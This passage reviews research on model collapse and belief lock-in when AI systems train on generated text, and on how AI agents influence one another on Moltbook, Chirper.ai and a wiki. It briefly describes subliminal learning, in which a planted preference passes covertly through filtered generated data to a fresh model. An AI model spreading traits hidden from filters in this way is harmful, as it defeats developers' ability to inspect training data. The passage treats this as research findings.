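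A model's *loss* is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. When trained without any generated data, the first science model had a loss of about 3 on mathematics, compared with about 2 for the mathematics model. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 5% and 14% per correct token. Once the training mixture included generated text, the science model's loss on mathematics also fell to about 2. It had gained some of the mathematics model's ability without being trained on that model's private data.

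The models' scores on each task also converged, which Vu and colleagues describe as homogenisation. But models with equal scores don't necessarily give the same answers, because they can make different mistakes.

Their mathematical analysis, which uses linear regression instead of language models, suggests why mixing can help. If a model's original data contain no information about some part of a problem, its estimates for that part will be biased. Another model's output can supply the missing information, and under certain conditions the bias of every model falls to zero. Small to moderate shares of generated data helped most, especially when the models started from very different data. When models train only on generated data, the random error grows with every generation, as it does for a single model.

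The experiment favoured sharing because the generated text always concerned the tasks in the test, whereas text from the open web would be less well targeted. On the other hand, Vu and colleagues assumed that all newly collected data is generated, but real web collections also contain new human writing.

### One model or sixteen?

Several specialised models might degrade less than one general model if each can supply what the others lack. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. They divided the same collection of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group. In every later round, each model wrote continuations of real passages. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output and divided it equally among the models again.

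They measured *perplexity* on a fixed set of real text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 2 gives about 7.

The single model started best because it had the most data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The 16 models started badly and improved. Hodel and West compared the groups by their average perplexity over all rounds so far:

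| Model | How long a single model was best | Best number of models over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 3 rounds | 4 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 2 rounds | 4 |

The best number of models depended on how long the process ran. For OPT-125m, it kept rising when the experiment was extended to 20 rounds. It also rose with model size, and for OPT-350m the best number over ten rounds was 16, the largest tested. The average over all rounds includes the 16 models' poor start, so the best number for the final round alone may be higher than the table suggests.

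Dividing the data has two effects that are hard to separate. The models become different, so each can learn something from the others' output. With 16 models, each also trains on only a sixteenth of the pool per round, so bad data can do less damage. Hodel and West propose an explanation that includes both effects: training helps a model when the data are closer to the truth than the model is, and harms it when they are further away. A model's own output is seldom closer to the truth than the model itself, but another model's output may be.

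In follow-up tests, neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the results. Adding more models of a similar kind didn't prevent collapse, and pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two models from the same family. This is decent evidence that differences between models matter, in addition to the smaller portions of data.

The main experiments always picked highly probable continuations, which tends to narrow the output, and each round's output replaced the previous round's. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most and shrank the differences between groups, but it hardly changed the optimal number. The models are also thousands of times smaller than current ones, so the figures of 4 and 16 can't be used to estimate how many developers the world needs.

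### Networks of models

In those experiments every model drew on the same pool. Real links are more selective, since a developer may train only on the output of its own larger model, for example. Wu and colleagues represent such links as a network and prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that its shape determines which models collapse. One of their examples has six members:

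| Member | Trains on | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | No |
| 2 | Nothing new | No |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | Only its own output | Yes |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | No |

Members 1 and 2 are stable sources, such as natural data or an old model that nobody updates. Model 6 does not train directly on a stable source but is safe because it learns from a model that does. Model 5 has direct access to a stable source but still collapses because its other source is a closed loop. A developer therefore needs to know where each of its sources gets its own data, but may have no way of finding out.

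Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study networks in which every model keeps training on real data of its own. They look for a *fixed point*, a state that another round of training would leave unchanged, and ask whether the models return to it after a small disturbance. Each link between models multiplies a disturbance by a factor that rises with the share of generated data and with how sensitive one model is to the other's output.

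The gains form a matrix with a row for each model that learns and a column for each model it learns from. Small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of this matrix has an absolute value below 1. For two models that learn only from each other, this means the product of the two gains must be less than 1. With gains of 1.5 and 0.5, a disturbance shrinks by a quarter each time it passes through both models, while with gains of 1.5 and 0.8, it may grow by 20%.

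The same limit applies to every closed loop in a larger network, but checking each loop separately isn't enough. If three models all learn from one another with gains of 0.6, the gains around any loop multiply to at most 0.36, yet the largest eigenvalue is 1.2. An eigenvalue below 1 would guarantee stability, but only against small disturbances around a fixed point, which may not exist. A value above 1 does not prove that the models will deteriorate.

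Models can be stable and still become more alike. Let r be the ratio of generated to real data, and let c measure how well connected the network is, from near 0 for separate clusters with weak links to 1 when all models draw on one another equally. If links run equally in both directions and the models reproduce their training data exactly, then

variance between models ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + rc)².

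With equal amounts of real and generated data (r = 1) and full connection (c = 1), at most a quarter of the original variance remains. With three times as much generated as real data, the limit falls to a sixteenth. If the amounts are equal but c is only 0.1, up to 83% can remain. Some difference persists because the real data pull each model back every round, as a stubborn agent's starting opinion does.

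Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on four image generators. Training on more generated data lowered image quality in all the networks. It also generally made the models' images more alike, as did denser links between models. The exception was a set of models trained in isolation, whose images stayed different partly because the models were deteriorating in different ways. A high diversity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are producing good images.

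### The loop through people

Generated text can also reach a model through people, who adopt an idea from a chatbot and repeat it in text that developers later use for training. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model this loop with one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. The people report their overall beliefs to the system, which combines them and announces the result, and everyone updates on it.

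The people make one mistake, which is to treat the system's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own earlier reports. Let a be the weight that the system gives each person's stated confidence, and b the weight that each person gives the system's. Confidence travels from N − 1 people to the system and back, so each trip multiplies it by (N − 1)ab. If

(N − 1)ab > 1,

this recycled confidence grows exponentially and eventually swamps all new measurements. The group is then certain to settle on a false value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth.

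With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the echo to grow. At 0.12 the product is 1.44, and after ten trips the system's users have counted an early piece of evidence about 38 times. With weights of 0.08 instead, the product is 0.64, and the echo fades to about 1% of its original strength after ten trips.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. "False" here means any value that isn't exactly right, so the group might lock in an estimate that is off by very little. The threshold also assumes that the system adds up people's confidence. If it gave all its users together the weight of one person, a would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become b > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence work against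 lock-in.

One simulation used 100 agents running GPT-4.1-Nano, each with a written opinion on one of four statements from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view. The agents believed the authority was an expert and updated their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

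This simulation shows what repeated messages can do, not what training does, because no model's weights changed. The agents also received no new evidence that could have corrected them. Every agent and the authority ran the same model, so a shared bias could have moved their opinions towards one end of the scale. Comparing these groups with agents that consult an authority unable to read their opinions would show how much the loop contributes.

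The evidence from real use is the drop in message diversity after new GPT versions, mentioned earlier. It comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models on a public website. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and counted a set of messages as diverse if its concepts were far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and checked whether the trend in diversity changed on each of the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. In their main analysis, the trend turned downwards on all three dates.

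A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, the date and other factors. All six versions pointed towards lower diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). Over the longer term, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also can't establish a complete feedback loop, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the new versions had learned from ideas that earlier versions spread.

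*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) suggests that retraining a language model on its users' writing need not make that writing more uniform. In its mathematical model, each writer settles on a mixture of their own preferred style and the style of a shared language model. If all writers give the language model the same weight w, any difference between two writers shrinks to 1 − w of its original size, whatever the language model's style is. Retraining therefore changes the style they share but doesn't shrink their differences further. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, each pass through the loop increases confidence. Thejaswi and colleagues don't model confidence, and they explicitly limit their analysis to style rather than what people think.

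### Loss of variety and change of belief

These studies measure quite different things, and few of them measure beliefs.

| Study | How outputs return | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Training | Loss on three sets of questions |
| Hodel and West | Training | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| Wei and colleagues | Training | Quality and similarity of images |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Messages | Positions on four statements |
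| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Possibly training | Variety of concepts in users' messages |
| Thejaswi and colleagues | Training, in a mathematical model | Writing style |

Only the simulation tracks positions, and it involves no training. Perplexity is a poor substitute for tracking positions because it averages over every token. Suppose the probability a model gives to the correct word in a statement of fact drops from 50% to 5%. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, that raises perplexity by only about 0.2%. A change of style can raise perplexity substantially without changing any belief.

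A group's beliefs could also drift while its output remains varied. Suppose the odds that a model's output favours one side of an issue are 10% higher than in its training data. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, an even split becomes 72–28 after ten generations. If half of the training data is always the original, evenly divided text, the drift stops at about 55–45. Keeping original data would therefore limit changes in belief as well as loss of variety, at least when the bias is this mild.

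There is better evidence that a single round of training on generated text can change what a model believes or prefers. Slocum and colleagues' planted facts are one example. Xie and Hu describe another, known as *subliminal learning*. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on that data. The copy also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered the data. Removing every text that states an opinion might therefore not stop the opinion from spreading. But the effect did not appear when the two models had different base models, so it should matter more between one developer's successive models than between rival developers' models.

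## What has been observed among AI systems already in use?

Researchers have studied AI agents on two social networks and a public wiki. Agents on the wiki appear to have copied one another's choices, but on Moltbook, the larger of the two networks, the most direct tests detected no influence between agents. These studies infer influence from what agents wrote and when they wrote it, rather than by comparing their answers to the same question before and after contact.

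### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit: agents post in topic-based communities, comment on posts and vote them up or down. They reach it through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent continuously on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe the routine:

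1. The owner installs a file from Moltbook, which tells the agent to add the forum to its regular tasks.
2. Every 30 minutes (every four hours before 5 February), the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook.
3. It works through the checklist, which has it look at the feed, perhaps comment and perhaps write a post.
4. It leaves the forum until the next check.

The owner also writes files that shape the agent's character. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these can specify its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Before an agent reads any posts, it may therefore already have instructions about what to believe.

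Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives 2.45 million for later that month. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only 184,909 agents that posted or commented between the launch and 6 October. The paper puts this at about 12% of registered accounts, but it is less than 8% of the 2.45 million. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%.

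Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.84 million comments in the early data that Li and colleagues collected up to 8 February.

The number of people behind the agents is also unclear. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the first 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on X, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 98.8% of those X accounts had the default picture and the typical one had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

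### Activity without much influence

Li and colleagues analysed 290,251 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. The forum's average topic stabilised quickly, while individual posts stayed varied and agents kept picking up new phrases and dropping old ones. Each agent changed little, and agents moved towards the average topic about as often as away from it. In the tests described earlier, which used shuffled scores and randomly chosen posts, votes and comments had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next.

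Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with one another. They conclude that the agents lacked a shared memory and had reached no consensus about who mattered. But with so few replies, the test is weak evidence of how far the agents agreed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found little conversation in a longer record of 1.3 million posts. About 60% of posts received no comments. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. A classifier found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative link to the post and only 0.01% disagreed with it. If that is right, most comments gave the post's author no reason to reconsider their views. But the classifier was trained on human debates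 and social media, so it may miss arguments that agents phrase differently.

The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat this as a sign that agents comment without properly reading, but speed is weak evidence of that. If 10,000 agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, five or six check it every second on average, so an agent could read a post carefully and still leave the first comment within a minute.

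De Marzo and colleagues found patterns of activity similar to people's. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and new comments became less frequent as a post aged, much as they do on Twitter. But a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. Their analysis excludes posts flooded by spam, which made up 0.8% of posts but held about half of all the comments they had stored.

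They attribute these regularities to agents that follow majorities and favour popular content. But attention can concentrate on a few posts without any agent changing its views. If a feed ranks posts by score and agents read only the top few, they will comment on the same posts whatever they believe. The human-like patterns are therefore compatible with the lack of influence that Li and colleagues found.

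### How much did people write?

Some of the most famous posts on Moltbook probably did not come from agents acting on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. (Ning Li was not part of the study by Li and colleagues.) The paper also cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

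Ning Li used posting times to estimate how common human involvement was. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in will make those intervals less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classified as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

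After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents, which provided a test of the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but an owner can reconnect an agent promptly without writing its posts.

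Irregular timing can also arise without a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the busiest agents and found that 99 kept irregular hours, yet they acted so fast, often less than a minute apart, that they were almost certainly automated. Moltbook's schedule also changed on 5 February, during Ning Li's two-week sample. An agent that posted ten times at four-hour intervals and then forty times at half-hour intervals would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even if no one had intervened.

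Other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and details of the owner's account, did not match the timing categories. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* uses posting patterns and profile statements to estimate that people steer 15–20% of active posters, a much lower figure. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) makes no estimate, because Moltbook does not verify whether an agent acts alone. People clearly wrote or directed some posts, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

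This uncertainty affects results that show ideas spreading as well as results that show agents staying the same. An idea may spread on Moltbook because people promote it, and agents may stay the same because their owners never update their instructions.

### Agents that grew more alike

Chirper.ai, an older network resembling X, provides some evidence of influence. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 32,000 agents on the platform, using about 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents usually started with a short "backstory", and each had a memory of its past posts and actions. At each step, the platform prompted the agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying or following another agent.

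Agents tended to follow others that were already similar to them, so similarity between connected agents does not by itself show influence. Hashemi and Macy measured how similarity changed with how long agents had been connected. After a year, similarity was about six times as high as at the start. Similarity also rose among agents with no backstory, so matching backstories can't explain the increase. Agents' posts also came to resemble their own backstories less over time.

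Hashemi and Macy reasonably describe this as consistent with social influence. Establishing influence would also require knowing how much unconnected agents converged over the same year, since all the agents may have drifted towards the same popular subjects. Pairs connected for a year are also a selected group, because their agents stayed active that long.

The measure itself may add to the increase in similarity. Hashemi and Macy represent each agent by the average embedding of its posts, and averaging reduces random differences. Suppose any two posts, whoever wrote them, have a similarity of 0.1. Two agents will then have a similarity of about 0.53 if each average covers ten posts, and about 0.85 if each covers fifty. Agents will therefore seem to converge as they write more, unless the averages cover equal numbers of posts.

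The study also classified 7,185 agents as liberal-leaning and 943 as conservative-leaning. That imbalance could come from the underlying model or the backstories, so it is not evidence that the agents persuaded one another.

### Agents that copied one another

In June 2026, thousands of agents working on a timed test found they could edit a small public wiki and began using it to help one another, though nobody had asked them to. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the public record, which preserves what each agent wrote and what it could see before writing it.

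The researchers built three simple models in which agents copy what they see, each with one adjustable number. The models reproduced how unevenly agents gathered on different pages and how often they used particular parts in their names. They also accounted for each page being consistent within itself but different from the others. This pattern resembles parallel groups in an experiment settling on different choices because each group copied its own early members.

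A good fit doesn't prove that copying was the only cause, because other processes can also produce a few crowded pages and many empty ones. Still, the record of what agents could see makes the case for copying much stronger than the final pages alone would. The agents were copying names and meeting places, and they usually had little reason to prefer one over another, so their behavior resembles the laboratory experiments with arbitrary letters more than a dispute about facts.

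### Why do laboratory agents conform more?

At least five differences could explain why agents conform so readily in experiments but seem hardly to influence one another on Moltbook.

| Possible explanation | In the laboratory | On Moltbook | Tested in the Moltbook studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible majority | The prompt often lists others' positions on one question | The feed mixes many subjects | No |
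| Short memory | Others' answers are in the prompt when the agent chooses | An agent may post long after reading something | No |
| Fixed instructions | Often a brief persona or none | Owners' files and Moltbook's checklist | Partly, for activity |
| Little rereading | The program shows agents the latest answers each round | Most authors never comment in their own threads | Partly, with four days of data |
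| Weak measures | Agents state an answer | Researchers compare the subjects of posts | No |

To study the effect of instructions, Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's files to identify six changes, then compared activity before and after each. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, Moltbook added a checklist with an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that limits and explicit steps change behaviour, while general advice does not.

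The same checklist made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority. This change is the most relevant to influence because it should expose agents to responses. But the share of threads in which the author took part barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so agents may have needed longer to adjust. The checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

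These comparisons have no control group, and Moltbook sometimes changed several rules at once. More importantly, the comparisons measure only how much agents posted, commented and voted. They support the idea that instructions control activity, but don't show whether fixed instructions stop agents from changing their beliefs.

Short memory can't be a complete explanation, because agents on the wiki and in the majority-force experiments conformed without any memory of earlier steps. They could do so because they saw the others' choices when they made their own. Memory matters more when an agent reads a post and writes about the same question hours later. Accounts differ on how much Moltbook agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they keep no memory between sessions, Li and colleagues say they have a memory, and *When Agents Talk* describes a memory file. What an agent retains may depend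 on how its owner set it up.

The measures are probably also too coarse to detect modest influence. Suppose an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.1 to a certain post. If the agent comments on that post and then writes one of its next 20 posts on the same subject, with a similarity of 0.7, the average over the 20 posts rises only to 0.13. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also allows that agents' social behaviour, if it exists, may look very different from human conversation.

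Of the five, the visible majority seems the most promising explanation, because it also fits the wiki. Researchers could test it by taking agents with their owners' real instructions and asking them all the same question. Some would first see a list of other agents' answers, while others would first see the same answers scattered through an ordinary feed. If only the first group conformed, the cause would be how the agents encountered the majority. Asking them again a day later would show whether memory also matters.

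### Chatbots that cite generated pages

Chatbots in everyday use also read other systems' text when they search the web. As described earlier, Druck and Smith ran a detector on pages cited by ChatGPT, and it classified many of them as AI-generated. The detector did not measure the pages' accuracy or identify which model had written them.

A citation shows that a chatbot was exposed to a page, but not whether the page changed its answer. The chatbot might have said the same thing without searching, or found the claim on another page. To test this, researchers would have to ask the question several times with the AI-generated page among the search results and several times without it. Even if the answers clearly differed, the page would have changed only those answers, since the next search may return other pages.
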